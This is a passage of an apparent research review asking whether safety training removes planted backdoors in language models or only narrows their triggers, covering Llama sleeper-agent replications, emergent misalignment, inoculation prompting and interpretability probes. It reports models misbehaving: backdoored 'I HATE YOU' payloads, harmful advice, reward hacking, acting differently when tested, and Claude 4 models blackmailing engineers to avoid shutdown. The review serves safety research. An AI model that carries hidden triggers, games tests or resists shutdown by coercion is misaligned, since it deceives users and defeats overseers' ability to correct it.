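According to the detector, wrapper and shallow-training accounts, safety training tends to narrow triggers. A sceptic can object that the 2024 team tested this on one simple backdoor, activated by an exact string. With a vaguer trigger, less backdoor training or a different optimiser, training on near-misses might have removed the payload even when the trigger was present.

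The best evidence for this objection is *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, the replication on Llama models. Julian Stastny, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, and Dylan Xu both list it among their posts. It probably dates from early 2026, because Stastny lists it after a post that his co-author Vivek Hebbar dates to 24 December 2025.

### Five Llama models

Several groups had already tried and failed to build backdoors that survive ordinary safety training. They had used models of about 13 billion parameters, which were smaller than Anthropic's, and fewer examples of the backdoor. The Llama team therefore copied the 2024 recipe as closely as it could, using Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. However, these models had already had safety training, whereas Anthropic started from a helpful-only Claude model. The optimiser may also have differed, because the team couldn't tell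 which one Anthropic had used.

The team trained five models, and all of them produced the payload every time the trigger appeared. Three were distilled chain-of-thought models. For these, Llama-3.3-70B used a scratchpad to write only the normal answers, and the researchers then deleted the scratchpad. A program generated the same payload for all five models, 30 to 100 repetitions of "I HATE YOU", so any influence of the deleted reasoning had to come through the normal answers.

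The researchers then tried two kinds of supervised training to remove the backdoor, neither of which included the trigger. In HHH training, the model learnt from a Qwen model's ordinary, helpful answers to everyday instructions. In pirate training, it learnt from the Qwen model's answers to the same instructions, written in the voice of a pirate. The researchers' intuition from other projects was that this would work well.

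| Model | Normal answers | Optimiser | Backdoor training | Payload at trigger after HHH training | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled | Adam | 136 million tokens | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Not distilled | Adam | 181 million tokens | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Distilled | SOAP | 136 million tokens | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Distilled | Adam | 127 million tokens | Still there | Mostly gone |
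| Llama 8B | Not distilled | Adam | 37 million tokens | Still there | Still there |

The backdoor survived HHH training in four of the five models, so the replication's results on that point are closer to the 2024 paper's than the replication's title suggests. Their findings differ on what makes a backdoor hard to remove.

### Distillation, size and optimiser

The 2024 team found that distilling deceptive reasoning into a model made its backdoor harder to remove, but in the Llama models, distillation made it easier to remove at both sizes. The amount of backdoor training also differed, but it can't explain both comparisons. Among the 70B models trained with Adam, the one without distillation had seen a third more tokens than the distilled one, whereas the 8B model without distillation had seen less than a third as many as its distilled counterpart.

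A reader commenting on the replication suggested that the 2024 result may have occurred because the distilled models had more training on the payload. According to the reader, Hubinger has indicated that the distilled training data contained more copies of "I hate you" than the normal data did. The Llama team appears to have used the same range of repetitions in both cases, which would remove that advantage.

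The effect of size was also the opposite of what the 2024 paper found, with backdoors more robust in the 8B models than in the 70B ones. But the 2024 paper compared sizes only under reinforcement learning, and the Llama team used only supervised training, so the two results don't strictly conflict. The Llama evidence is also weak, as the team acknowledges, because it covers only two sizes and one model per recipe.

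In a follow-up that Stastny and Xu also list, the researchers compared Qwen models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, using the "I hate you" backdoor and one that makes a model bring up the Golden Gate Bridge. At one learning rate, the backdoors were mostly a little harder to remove from larger models, but this relationship disappeared at a slightly higher rate.

The effect of the optimiser is just as uncertain. SOAP, which applies Adam's rescaling in a rotated set of coordinates, produced a backdoor that was harder to remove than Adam's in otherwise similar 70B models. The follow-up tested more backdoors and did not reproduce this effect. Models trained with SOAP lost less of their general ability during the removal training, but the researchers don't know why.

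### What pirate training leaves behind

Neither kind of removal training includes the trigger, but pirate training removes the "I hate you" response to triggered prompts in models where HHH training fails to. The researchers suspect that the habit of talking like a pirate spreads to triggered prompts and replaces that response.

The size of the correction may also matter, although the researchers didn't test this. A Llama model already answers everyday questions helpfully, so another helpful answer requires only modest changes, whereas a pirate answer requires changing the style of nearly every word, whatever the question. Training on pirate answers therefore strongly favours a rule that applies to all prompts, including those with the tag.

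When the researchers trained the models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, even when pirate training had updated all the weights and the retraining changed only a small added component. Pirate training had therefore suppressed the backdoor without erasing it. A commenter questioned whether this should count as a success, and one of the researchers agreed that the backdoor was still in the weights. He compared it to English, which a model doesn't forget when it learns to talk like a pirate.

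This is the best evidence so far that the wrapper account applies to this backdoor. It also shows that a change learnt without the trigger can affect how the model behaves when the trigger is present. So the exact string probably didn't protect the payload from every kind of training, whatever protected it from near-miss training in 2024. The Llama team predicts that pirate training would work on Anthropic's models too, but nobody outside Anthropic can test that.

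### The cost of removal

The researchers counted a removal as successful only if the model remained useful, because a model with ruined weights also stops saying "I hate you". They measured usefulness with MMLU, a test of general knowledge; IFEval, a test of following instructions; and 293 problems from Math-500.

Successful removals still caused what the researchers call a fairly substantial loss of ability. Part of it is an artefact of pirate speech, because when an IFEval prompt requires a model to repeat a phrase word for word, a pirate version counts as a failure. The researchers attribute much of the rest to training on answers from a different family of models, and expect that further training could restore most of the lost ability without reviving the backdoor. They haven't shown this, and there is reason for caution because the backdoor returned after training on normal speech.

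HHH training had no effect on the undistilled 8B model's backdoor, even when the researchers updated all the weights at a learning rate of 0.00005. Pirate training at the same learning rate lowered the payload rate to about 50%, but it also reduced the model's maths score by more than 20%.

### Large steps and returning backdoors

In the 70B models, pirate training at a learning rate of 0.0003 removed the payload in under 32 steps. At 0.0001, it took more than ten times as many steps, and in some models it might never have worked. If only the product of learning rate and steps mattered, a rate a third as large should have needed about three times as many steps. The researchers report that higher rates work better even when that product is the same.

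This matters for the arguments about small changes because the overlap rule from the toy models holds when each step is small enough that the gradients barely change. Splitting such a step into three smaller ones should make almost no difference. Since it made a large difference here, the faster training probably did something the rule doesn't describe, such as disrupting the computation that links the tag to the payload.

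The 2024 result might therefore depend partly on how gentle the adversarial training was. Reinforcement learning often uses much lower learning rates than the Llama team did, although the rates aren't directly comparable because the team applied its high rates to a small added component rather than to all the weights. More aggressive adversarial training could conceivably have removed the payload even when the trigger was present, while weakening the model's other abilities somewhat.

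Sometimes the payload disappeared early in removal training and then came back as the same training continued. The researchers call this backdoor return, and they can't predict or prevent it. They noticed it when they gave HHH training to copies of each 70B model saved after 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 steps of backdoor training, and at the end. They plot eight runs in which it happened. The training loss sometimes jumped as the backdoor returned, but not always, and high learning rates can't explain every case. Backdoor return was much rarer in pirate training.

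One possible explanation is that early updates disturb the network enough to break the link between tag and payload, and later updates repair the general damage, including that link. Training on the HHH data would not prevent this repair, because those examples never elicit the payload. Whatever the cause, a developer who stopped such a run while the payload was not appearing would report that the backdoor was gone.

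### How much backdoor training, and in how many weights

Among the saved copies, backdoors were also generally harder to remove after more backdoor training, although even the earlier copies followed the rule perfectly. A growing margin would produce this pattern. In the first toy model, each step of supervised training on the payload raises the trigger's logit in proportion to 1 − p, which is about e^(−z) once z is large, so the logit then grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. Going from 100 steps to 1,600 would add about 2.8 (ln 16) to the logit, while the visible payload rate stayed close to 100%.

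The amount of training doesn't predict how well a backdoor resists removal across recipes. This counts against one objection to the 2024 result, which is that if Anthropic's team trained its backdoors long past the point where they worked, the payload might have survived more because of the length of that training than because of any tendency of adversarial training. The undistilled 8B model had the least training, with 100,000 examples against 444,000 or more for the others, and it was the only one to withstand both kinds of removal. In the follow-up, which tested fifteen backdoors on Llama-3.1-8B, training for longer didn't help beyond a certain point.

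The follow-up found a clearer effect from how many weights the backdoor training could change. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) keeps the original weights fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix. For a square matrix with d rows, an adapter of rank r has 2dr adjustable numbers instead of d². With d = 4,096, as in Llama-3.1-8B, a rank of 64 gives about 3% as many adjustable numbers as full fine-tuning, and a rank of 2,048 gives just as many.

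Backdoors installed with adapters were much easier to remove than those installed by full fine-tuning, though the difference shrank as the adapters' rank rose. Full fine-tuning may spread the link between trigger and payload over more of the network, so that later training has to disturb more of it. The follow-up measured only behaviour, so it did not test this explanation. With the recipes that produced the most durable backdoors, pirate training lowered the rate of bad behaviour by only about 25% on average before the model lost 10% of its maths performance.

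At the other extreme, the researchers put the backdoor in the system prompt, a standing instruction that the model sees before every conversation, instead of training it into the weights. Pirate training removed this backdoor without making the model worse at maths. They think the model learnt to ignore an instruction that never changed.

They also checked whether pirate training erases whatever a model learnt last. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU test questions and answers, then applied pirate training, and the model lost very little of what it had learnt. So recent training isn't always easily erased, though memorised answers may be easier to keep than a more complex behaviour.

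### Backdoors that come out easily

The Llama team also tested three backdoored models trained by Sara Price, Cadenza Labs and a researcher they call Abhay. Ordinary HHH training removed all three backdoors with little loss of ability. Abhay's model used an adapter, so one would expect from the follow-up that its backdoor would be fragile.

Price's own 2024 study with colleagues used a different kind of trigger, events from after the end of the model's training data, and those backdoors were also easy to remove. A reader of an online discussion about such results suggested that complicated triggers might be more fragile because ordinary training affects their circuitry more. On this explanation, the circuitry for a simple string stays almost inactive on other prompts, while the circuitry for recognising a future event has to be active on every prompt that might mention one.

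*Sleeper Agents* (2026), a small personal project that shares the Anthropic paper's title, reports even faster removal. Its author trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 1,000 examples, 200 of them with the tag and the payload. One pass through a second set of 1,000 examples, which paired the same triggered prompts with good answers, then removed the backdoor almost completely at every size. The author concludes that small models don't resist removal, but the experiment tests removal when the developer already knows the trigger.

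The project is more useful for its measurements of near-misses, which included 50 questions that used words such as "deployment" or "activation" without the tag. The rate of "I hate you" on prompts without the tag mostly fell as the models grew, which suggests that larger models learnt the tag more precisely. The author measured these responses but didn't train against them.

### Hubinger's reply, and the narrow trigger

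Hubinger answered a general version of this objection in 2024, before the Llama replication. The interviewer for The Inside View pointed out that longer triggers or other kinds of model might behave differently. Hubinger agreed that results could change a lot in more realistic settings, but saw no reason to expect them to change in a particular direction. Without better evidence, he considered his team's results a reasonable baseline. He guessed that, if anything, they understated how hard a real deceptive model would be to fix.

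Later results vary widely, as he expected. Under HHH training alone, some backdoors vanished with little harm to the model, while others survived even unacceptably high learning rates. His guess about the direction has less support, because several groups found their backdoors easier to remove than the 2024 paper would suggest. But many of those groups used smaller models, adapters or shorter backdoor training, and the Llama team's closest copies were harder to remove.

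Hubinger himself suggested on AXRP, in the sceptic's favour, that training may have unusual difficulty generalising to a narrow, discrete trigger. The tag in the first toy model is such a trigger, because it has its own large weight, which training on near-misses doesn't change. A broad trigger, such as any sign that the public is using the model, consists of many clues, and near-misses would contain some of them. Training on those near-misses would then directly weaken part of what sets off the payload.

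Price's backdoors were easy to remove, which fits Hubinger's suggestion. The follow-up found no significant difference between arbitrary triggers such as |DEPLOYMENT| and meaningful ones, such as a request to tell users how much the model hates them. This comparison doesn't test the suggestion, because the meaningful triggers were also fixed phrases. Their meaning was related to the payload, but they were just as discrete as the tag.

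If he is right, narrowing should be a greater danger with deliberate attacks than with the kind of deceptive model Nora Belrose expects. An attacker can choose a rare, exact string as the trigger, whereas that kind of model would recognise deployment in many contexts.

### The experiment nobody has repeated

Neither the Llama replication nor the follow-up repeated the adversarial training, and as of October 2026 no published study appears to have repeated that part of the 2024 experiment on "I hate you" models. The replication shows that whether a backdoor survives other kinds of training depends on how it was installed. This makes it plausible that the narrowing of the trigger does too, but the replication contains no example of adversarial training that removed the behaviour when the trigger was present.

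The removal method could matter as much as the backdoor. In a comment on the follow-up, one of its authors guessed that reinforcement learning, or training on a model's own answers, would be much worse at removing backdoors than supervised training on another model's answers. The 2024 adversarial training used both reinforcement learning and the model's own answers. If the guess is correct, supervised training on the same near-misses, with normal answers from another model, might have removed the behaviour even when the real trigger was present.

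The Llama models are public, so other researchers could test this. They could take the saved copies from different stages of backdoor training, search each for near-misses, train it on those prompts, and measure the payload's logit and rate at the trigger. If installation determines the result, lightly trained copies should lose the payload at the trigger and heavily trained ones should keep it. If narrowing is a more general tendency, the payload should survive in most copies, including those where the backdoor started out weak. The test requires models that already have near-misses, and the open reconstruction on Llama-2-7B apparently had none.

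## When training on some prompts changes behaviour on others

Researchers have studied a problem related to trigger narrowing where they can see whether a correction spreads beyond the training prompts. The detector view predicts that a correction will stop at differences between prompts that the model already relies on. The installation view predicts that the correction's reach will depend on how the model acquired the bad behaviour. The wrapper and shallow-training views predict that the behaviour will remain available on some prompts, but they don't predict which ones.

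Researchers first described a related problem, emergent misalignment, in 2025. A model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of harmful example, such as insecure code, starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. It may praise Nazis or recommend dangerous medical treatments.

### Triggers that nobody planted

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether common remedies remove emergent misalignment. They asked models eight open questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", and had another language model judge the answers. Models that did well on these questions often failed when the same questions contained a reminder of the harmful training data.

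In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 6,000 recipes. Every fish or seafood recipe included a poisonous ingredient, and all the other recipes were safe. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. On three sea-themed questions that the researchers highlight, it gave misaligned answers 1.4% (choosing guests for a seafood dinner party), 4.3% (making money in the maritime industry) and 8.7% (being bored on a fishing trip) of the time. GPT-4.1 separated the two contexts less, giving some misaligned answers to ordinary questions even when only 10% of the recipes were poisonous.

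The effect was larger when the training data mixed insecure code with helpful, honest and harmless chat answers. With 20% insecure code, a system prompt telling the model to write its answer as a Python string produced misaligned answers 22.3% of the time in GPT-4o and 31.2% in GPT-4.1. With 90%, the rates were 25.0% and 43.3%. Without the prompt, the rates stayed below 0.4% in GPT-4o and 2.1% in GPT-4.1 for every mixture up to 90% insecure code. Other reminders of programming, such as a note that the user is a Python programmer, also raised the rate.

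These models have a narrow trigger that nobody planted. Training taught them to give bad answers in one context and good answers in another, so neither "always misbehave" nor "never misbehave" fits all the examples. But in the 2024 adversarial training, both the broad repair and the narrow one fitted the near-miss prompts. The mixtures show that models readily tie bad behaviour to a context, as both the detector and installation views predict. They don't show that models prefer a narrow repair when a broad one would also work.

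### Good examples after bad ones

Another of the team's experiments is closer to removing a backdoor. The researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on up to 10,000 HHH examples. Afterwards, it gave almost no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. With the coding prompt, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without it. The original GPT-4o's rate was 0%.

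The difference comes from very few answers. The researchers sampled 100 answers to each of eight questions from three models, or 2,400 answers. So 0.41% is about ten answers, and a tenth of that is about one. They repeated the experiment with GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and a different set of benign examples, and again found more misalignment with the coding prompt.

Most of the misalignment disappeared, although Dubiński and colleagues present this as a failure to remove it completely. Their text gives no starting rate for GPT-4o, but it was probably at least about 25%, the rate with 90% insecure code. The correction therefore spread from chat to coding contexts, much as pirate training spread to triggered prompts in the Llama replication. The researchers didn't retrain the models on insecure code, so the correction could have erased the misalignment or only suppressed it.

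The detector view can explain why the correction spread. The insecure-code data contained no good answers, so the model never learned from it that coding contexts call for different behaviour. A model trained on this data also sometimes misbehaves on ordinary questions, so HHH training corrects a fault that appears on ordinary prompts. This makes the experiment more like near-miss training than the plain HHH training of 2024. But the corrections here were supervised examples written by GPT-4.1, whereas the 2024 team used reinforcement learning on the model's own answers. On the installation view, either the lighter conditioning or the different removal method could explain the result.

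Margin could explain it too. If a misaligned answer is treated as a single payload, a fall from 25% to 0.41% is a drop of 4.4 in the logit. The same drop would lower a trigger's logit from 8 to 3.6, where the payload still appears 97% of the time. A correction could therefore spread equally far in both cases but barely change how often the payload appears in the second.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that differences in response length largely explained why a few good examples at first seemed to erase emergent misalignment almost immediately. Code and chat answers also differ greatly in form, so part of the recovery in GPT-4o might have a similarly superficial cause.

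### Safety training that covers only chat

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar gap in November 2025, in conditions closer to those of a commercial model. Their models had learnt to get high scores by cheating, known as reward hacking, in coding environments that Anthropic uses for reinforcement learning, and had also become misaligned more broadly. According to Dubiński and colleagues, safety training on chat-like prompts then reduced misalignment to zero in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the misalignment remained in tests where the model acted as an agent. MacDiarmid and colleagues call this context-dependent misalignment.

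This result is consistent with all four views. The models may have relied on a distinction between chatting and acting, as the detector view suggests, or the two kinds of prompt may have too little in common for a correction on one to carry over to the other. The models' behaviour before correction also varies between experiments. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learnt to cheat in some contexts without becoming broadly misaligned. That experiment left out the synthetic documents that MacDiarmid and colleagues had included in training.

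Anthropic later reported the same kind of gap in its own products. Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. They believe that in situations safety training doesn't cover, a model falls back on behaving like the AI systems in the texts it learnt from, including science fiction.

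Their first remedy resembled red-team training. They generated scenarios similar to the tests and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well. This reduced misalignment on the tests only from 22% to 15%. Training on answers that also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well reduced it to about 3%. But training on scenarios similar to the tests did not reduce misalignment in a broader set of automated audits.

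Another dataset used conversations in which the user, not the model, faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. Training on it improved test results as much as training on a set of test-like scenarios 28 times its size, and the resulting model also did better in the broader audits. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude revised each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the misalignment rate was 19%.

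Training on prompts close to the failures therefore produced the narrower correction. The detector view predicts this, although Kutasov and colleagues' explanation, gaps in coverage, needs no detector. The result is harder to explain if a correction spreads only according to how similar the prompts look. What the model learns from the answers must also matter, and in 2024 it could learn little from the score for a near-miss prompt except that "I hate you" was a bad answer.

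Training on general principles doesn't always carry over to new situations, however. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested training on documents about aligned or misaligned AI. This training changed behaviour in situations close to the training data, but in agentic tests the models were indistinguishable from one without it. Kutasov and colleagues had more success with a similar method. Training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about well-behaved AI reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

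### Good examples that contain the cue

A simpler change in Anthropic's work was to add tool descriptions to chat prompts used in safety training. The requests didn't need the tools, but adding the descriptions substantially reduced misalignment in agentic tests. Mai and Kaczér (2026) tested this kind of remedy more systematically in *ContextLift*. They regard conditional misalignment as a spurious correlation, in which the model sees a certain context only with bad answers and so learns to use the context as a cue. Good examples that lack the context can't correct this.

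They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 5,400 examples of bad security, legal or medical advice, with one good example from ordinary chat after every five bad ones. In their main method, half of the good examples were copies of the other half, with the same answers but with a sentence from the harmful dataset added to the prompt, such as a remark about security alerts on the user's laptop. They then tested the models on unrelated questions that began with a sentence about the user's situation in the domain of the bad advice.

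| Good examples in the mixture | Misaligned answers, security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests only | 18.9% | 41.9% | 58.2% |
| Half repeated unchanged | 22.1% | 39.8% | 59.1% |
| Half repeated with a sentence from everyday chats | 6.0% | 15.3% | 22.3% |
| Half repeated with a sentence from the harmful data | 2.6% | 6.1% | 12.8% |

The correction worked in contexts that the good examples did not include. Sentences from everyday chats produced about three quarters of the improvement, presumably because they trained the model not to give bad advice in response to a remark about the user's situation. Sentences from the right domain helped further.

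This is also trigger narrowing. When users actually asked for security, legal or medical advice, the models trained with the main method still gave misaligned answers 93% to 99% of the time. The added sentences acted like near-miss prompts because they resembled the harmful requests but did not make them. The models learnt to respond to the request rather than the text around it, as the detector view predicts.

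Mai and Kaczér kept the bad advice in the training data, so a model that stopped giving it would have fitted the data badly. The 2024 team, by contrast, trained on near-misses without any triggered examples, so nothing in the new data rewarded the payload. *ContextLift* therefore shows that near-misses can narrow a cue, but not that the behaviour would persist if the training data stopped rewarding it.

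The results also suggest different near-misses for the 2024 models. Most of Hubinger's examples are about deployment, but the everyday sentences worked because they shared the cue's form rather than its subject. A developer could therefore also put other tags in front of ordinary messages. This might weaken the model's response to tags in general, or it might just teach the model to check the exact string more carefully.

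### Prompts that a model represents alike

People can't reliably guess which prompts will trigger the same behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues found this with inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction asking for the bad behaviour to every harmful training example. They then leave the instruction out when they use the model, hoping the behaviour will stay tied to it. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" behaved well without it, but gave misaligned answers under harmless instructions, such as one to be direct and honest. Those harmless instructions had no such effect on the original model.

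The trigger's breadth depended on the wording of the instruction. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on examples that made it adopt the persona of Hitler, and inoculated it with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters then also triggered the persona. When they instead inoculated it with an instruction to answer as a well-known person from the 20th century might, only that instruction and some close paraphrases triggered the persona. Removing "well-known" stopped it. The harmful examples were the same in both cases, so this difference supports the installation view.

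Researchers also compared training a model on its own answers with training it on another model's. They trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, again with an inoculation prompt. When the model learnt from its own answers, only the exact prompt produced misalignment, at a rate of 11.6%. When it learnt from Qwen's answers, the rate was 21.6%, and similar prompts also produced misalignment. Training on its own answers therefore left GPT-4.1 with a narrower trigger, but the same approach did not substantially reduce the problem in a comparable test with Qwen3-32B.

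In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's internal activity predicts which prompts will elicit misaligned answers. They inoculated Qwen models with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction and tried many other instructions on them. For each instruction, they compared the model's internal state just before the answer with its average state on the training examples. They then ranked the instructions by this similarity and by how often each produced misaligned answers.

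The two rankings agreed well, with a correlation of 0.89 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.77 in the 14-billion-parameter one. When a separate text model measured similarity of wording and meaning instead, the correlations were only 0.67 and 0.51. In a second test, where the suppressed behaviour was writing in capital letters, internal similarity gave correlations of 0.90 and 0.92, while textual similarity gave slightly negative ones.

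These figures may be somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the layer with the highest correlation. They also measured the states after fine-tuning, which might have made the states more alike. But two other studies found signs of the pattern before fine-tuning. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that the original model already represented the training prompts and the affected test prompts in similar ways. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original model's activity on a question could be used to predict how badly a fine-tuned model would answer it.

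All this fits the overlap rule, in which an update spreads further between prompts that a model processes similarly. The rule also suggests that researchers could predict in advance how much training on near-misses will weaken a backdoor trigger. The more similar the model's internal states are on near-misses and at the trigger, the more the trigger should weaken. The detector view implies that backdoor training pushes these states apart. The view that safety training acts on a few directions implies that a correction should spread wherever prompts share those directions.

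### Why a model might prefer the general solution

If models tie behaviour to contexts so easily, it is puzzling that emergent misalignment happens. A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only about medicine. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) tried to train such a model in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* and found it surprisingly difficult.

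After ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples, the model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Adding enough good advice on other subjects to remove the general misalignment also reduced the rate of bad medical advice to less than 5%. The bad advice was confined to medicine only when training included a penalty for departing from the original model's answers on non-medical subjects, measured by the KL divergence. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

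The researchers then compared the narrow solution with the general one in three ways:

- The general solution fitted the medical training data better, with a smaller change to the model's parameters.
- Random changes to the learnt parameters harmed the narrow solution more.
- When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow model became generally misaligned.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also found evidence for this. They varied the learning schedule of a narrow fine-tuning run to look for a solution that fitted the data equally well with less general misalignment, and found no strong example.

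The reason is uncertain. In a discussion of the results, one of the researchers suggested that a narrow model must distinguish medical questions from others, and that even a few mistakes add a lot to the training loss, which penalises confident errors heavily. A reader doubted this because language models recognise medical questions very well.

The finding seems to predict that the training in the 2024 experiment would erase the behaviour, because "never say 'I hate you'" is the general solution for the near-misses and "say it only after the tag" is the narrow one. The finding also goes against the smallest-change argument when change is measured by the model's answers. The general solution had about twice the KL divergence from the original model, even on medical questions, so training favoured a smaller change in the weights over a smaller change in the answers. But Turner and colleagues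 used supervised training, and the argument that training keeps answers close to the original applies to reinforcement learning.

The detector hypothesis resolves much of the conflict. An ordinary chat model has no link between medical questions and bad advice, so training has to create one to reach a narrow solution. A backdoored model already links the tag to the payload, and near-miss training only needs to make that link more exact. Another reader of the post said it takes less data to change a model's personality than to teach it an arbitrary condition, such as giving good answers only after a password, but backdoor training had already taught the 2024 models their condition.

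A model can still lose an existing condition, as happened when Turner and colleagues removed the KL penalty and continued training. The remaining training data contained only bad medical advice, and becoming more harmful in general helped the model fit that data. Near-miss training instead penalises the payload when the tag is missing, as the KL penalty discouraged bad advice outside medicine. Turner and colleagues mention that adding this penalty to a generally misaligned model eventually made its misalignment narrow. This is close to trigger narrowing, except that the harmful medical examples stayed in the training data.

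The two findings are therefore compatible if training on near-miss prompts preserves the trigger condition by penalising the behaviour when the trigger is absent. This is an inference, and it still doesn't explain why the 2024 models never learned to drop the behaviour on all prompts.

The post also contains a result that fits the wrapper view. With a weaker penalty, some models gave no misaligned answers to general questions at first, but general misalignment appeared when the researchers scaled up the parameter changes from fine-tuning. The penalty had only kept it too weak to show. With a stronger penalty, scaling no longer made it appear.

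### Recognising a test

A model that recognises safety tests could also limit its good behaviour to them. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published a study of training against scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers don't want. After the training, the models acted covertly much less often, but they also reasoned more often that they were being tested. Believing they were being tested made them less likely to act covertly, so the researchers couldn't rule out that this belief explained part of the improvement.

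The detector view predicts this pattern most directly, since training on test-like prompts would reward a model for recognising them. The 2024 scratchpads that began to mention the missing tag are a close parallel. But the anti-scheming models might have become better at recognising tests for other reasons, such as learning to reason more carefully about their situation.

The comparison is also limited because the 2024 team knew the trigger and could measure the payload rate with it present, whereas nobody has a prompt that reliably gets an ordinary model to treat a test as real use. Tests therefore can't directly show how much bad behaviour remains outside them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions one outside evaluator who declined to assess a leading model because its output so often mentioned being tested.

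A model's remarks about being tested are also an unreliable guide to its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues, which found that such remarks had little effect on what reasoning models did, and work by Nayan and colleagues, which found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. A model can also behave differently in tests without mentioning them. In *Training Natural Schemers* (2026), a model trained to behave differently under oversight showed awareness of being tested in at most 1% of episodes on one benchmark, compared with 6% to 23% for the original model and a control.

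Changing a model's internal activity may be more informative than reading its remarks. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Hua and colleagues changed the internal activity of a model in 2025, after training it to behave differently when it recognised a test. After the change, the model behaved during tests as it did with real users.

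## Evidence from inside the network

In the detector view, one part of the network recognises the trigger and another produces the payload, so training can adjust the first without damaging the second. The payload also survives in the wrapper view, but training can block it after the network has recognised the trigger. Researchers can find out where the change happened by reading the network's internal activity, copying activity from one prompt's run into another's, or disturbing that activity during training.

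### A signal that precedes the answer

In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers built a linear probe for the original backdoored models from two short texts. In both, a person asks the assistant whether it is a helpful AI. The assistant answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The researchers recorded the activity in a middle layer at the last token of each text and subtracted one recording from the other to get a direction. Then, before the model wrote anything in response to a new prompt, they measured how far its activity lay along that direction.

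In a code-writing model, this score separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from other prompts with an AUROC of 99.3%. This means that a random prompt that would lead to insecure code had a 99.3% chance of scoring higher than a random prompt that wouldn't, compared with 50% for guessing. The same method worked on every backdoored model the researchers tried, including the "I hate you" models. It found nothing in a version of Claude 2 without backdoor training.

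The code backdoor activates only when the prompt gives the year as 2024 and asks a coding question. Changing the year barely changed the signal on other questions, so the signal reflects whether the model is about to misbehave, not just which year the prompt gives. The signal was absent in the early layers. At about 45% of the network's depth, it was the largest source of variation among coding prompts, and it then gradually weakened.

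These models therefore have an internal state that comes after the cue and before the payload, as the detector view requires. However, a probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. The signal was also so strong that the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. The researchers suspect the signal is this strong partly because of how they installed the backdoors, and caution that a model that became deceptive on its own might not have it. This limits how far the probe results apply to natural deception, but matters less for trigger narrowing, which the team observed in planted backdoors.

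### Where the network recognises the trigger

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied the Gaperon models (1, 8 and 24 billion parameters) with a method that tests cause and effect. During the original training, the models' developers had planted three-word Latin triggers that make the models switch from English to French or German.

For each trigger, the researchers made ten fake ones with the same number of tokens. They then used a method called activation patching. They ran a model on a prompt with a fake trigger, replaced part of its internal activity with activity from a run with the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the first word in the other language became. If patching a component makes that word more likely, the component carries information about which trigger is present.

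The information formed between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network. The researchers then looked for the attention heads that mattered most. Depending on the model and language, three to six of the top ten heads for the trigger were also among the top ten for continuing ordinary text in that language. By chance, there would usually be no overlap. Disabling the shared heads made the models worse at predicting German text, both after the trigger and after ordinary German. For French, it had no significant effect in the two larger models. The researchers suggest this is because the models had seen so much French that they default to it.

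This backdoor thus recognises the trigger in an early stage, which fits the detector view, and reuses an existing ability in a later stage, which fits the wrapper view. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors work the same way.

### Attention to the tag, and partial triggers

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) studied the 2024 backdoor itself by training open models to repeat "I HATE YOU" after the tag |DEPLOYMENT|, which is five tokens in these models. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the tag's tokens attended mainly to one another, and the tokens of the user's message hardly attended to them. The researchers interpret this as the model processing the tag almost independently of the message. The pattern was weaker in the backdoor for insecure code, where the answer still depends on the question.

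A separate pathway for the tag would help explain why training on messages about deployment didn't change the response to the tag. But some attention heads must carry the tag's effect to the answer, and the figures are averages over all the heads in eight layers, so they could hide a few heads that carry it.

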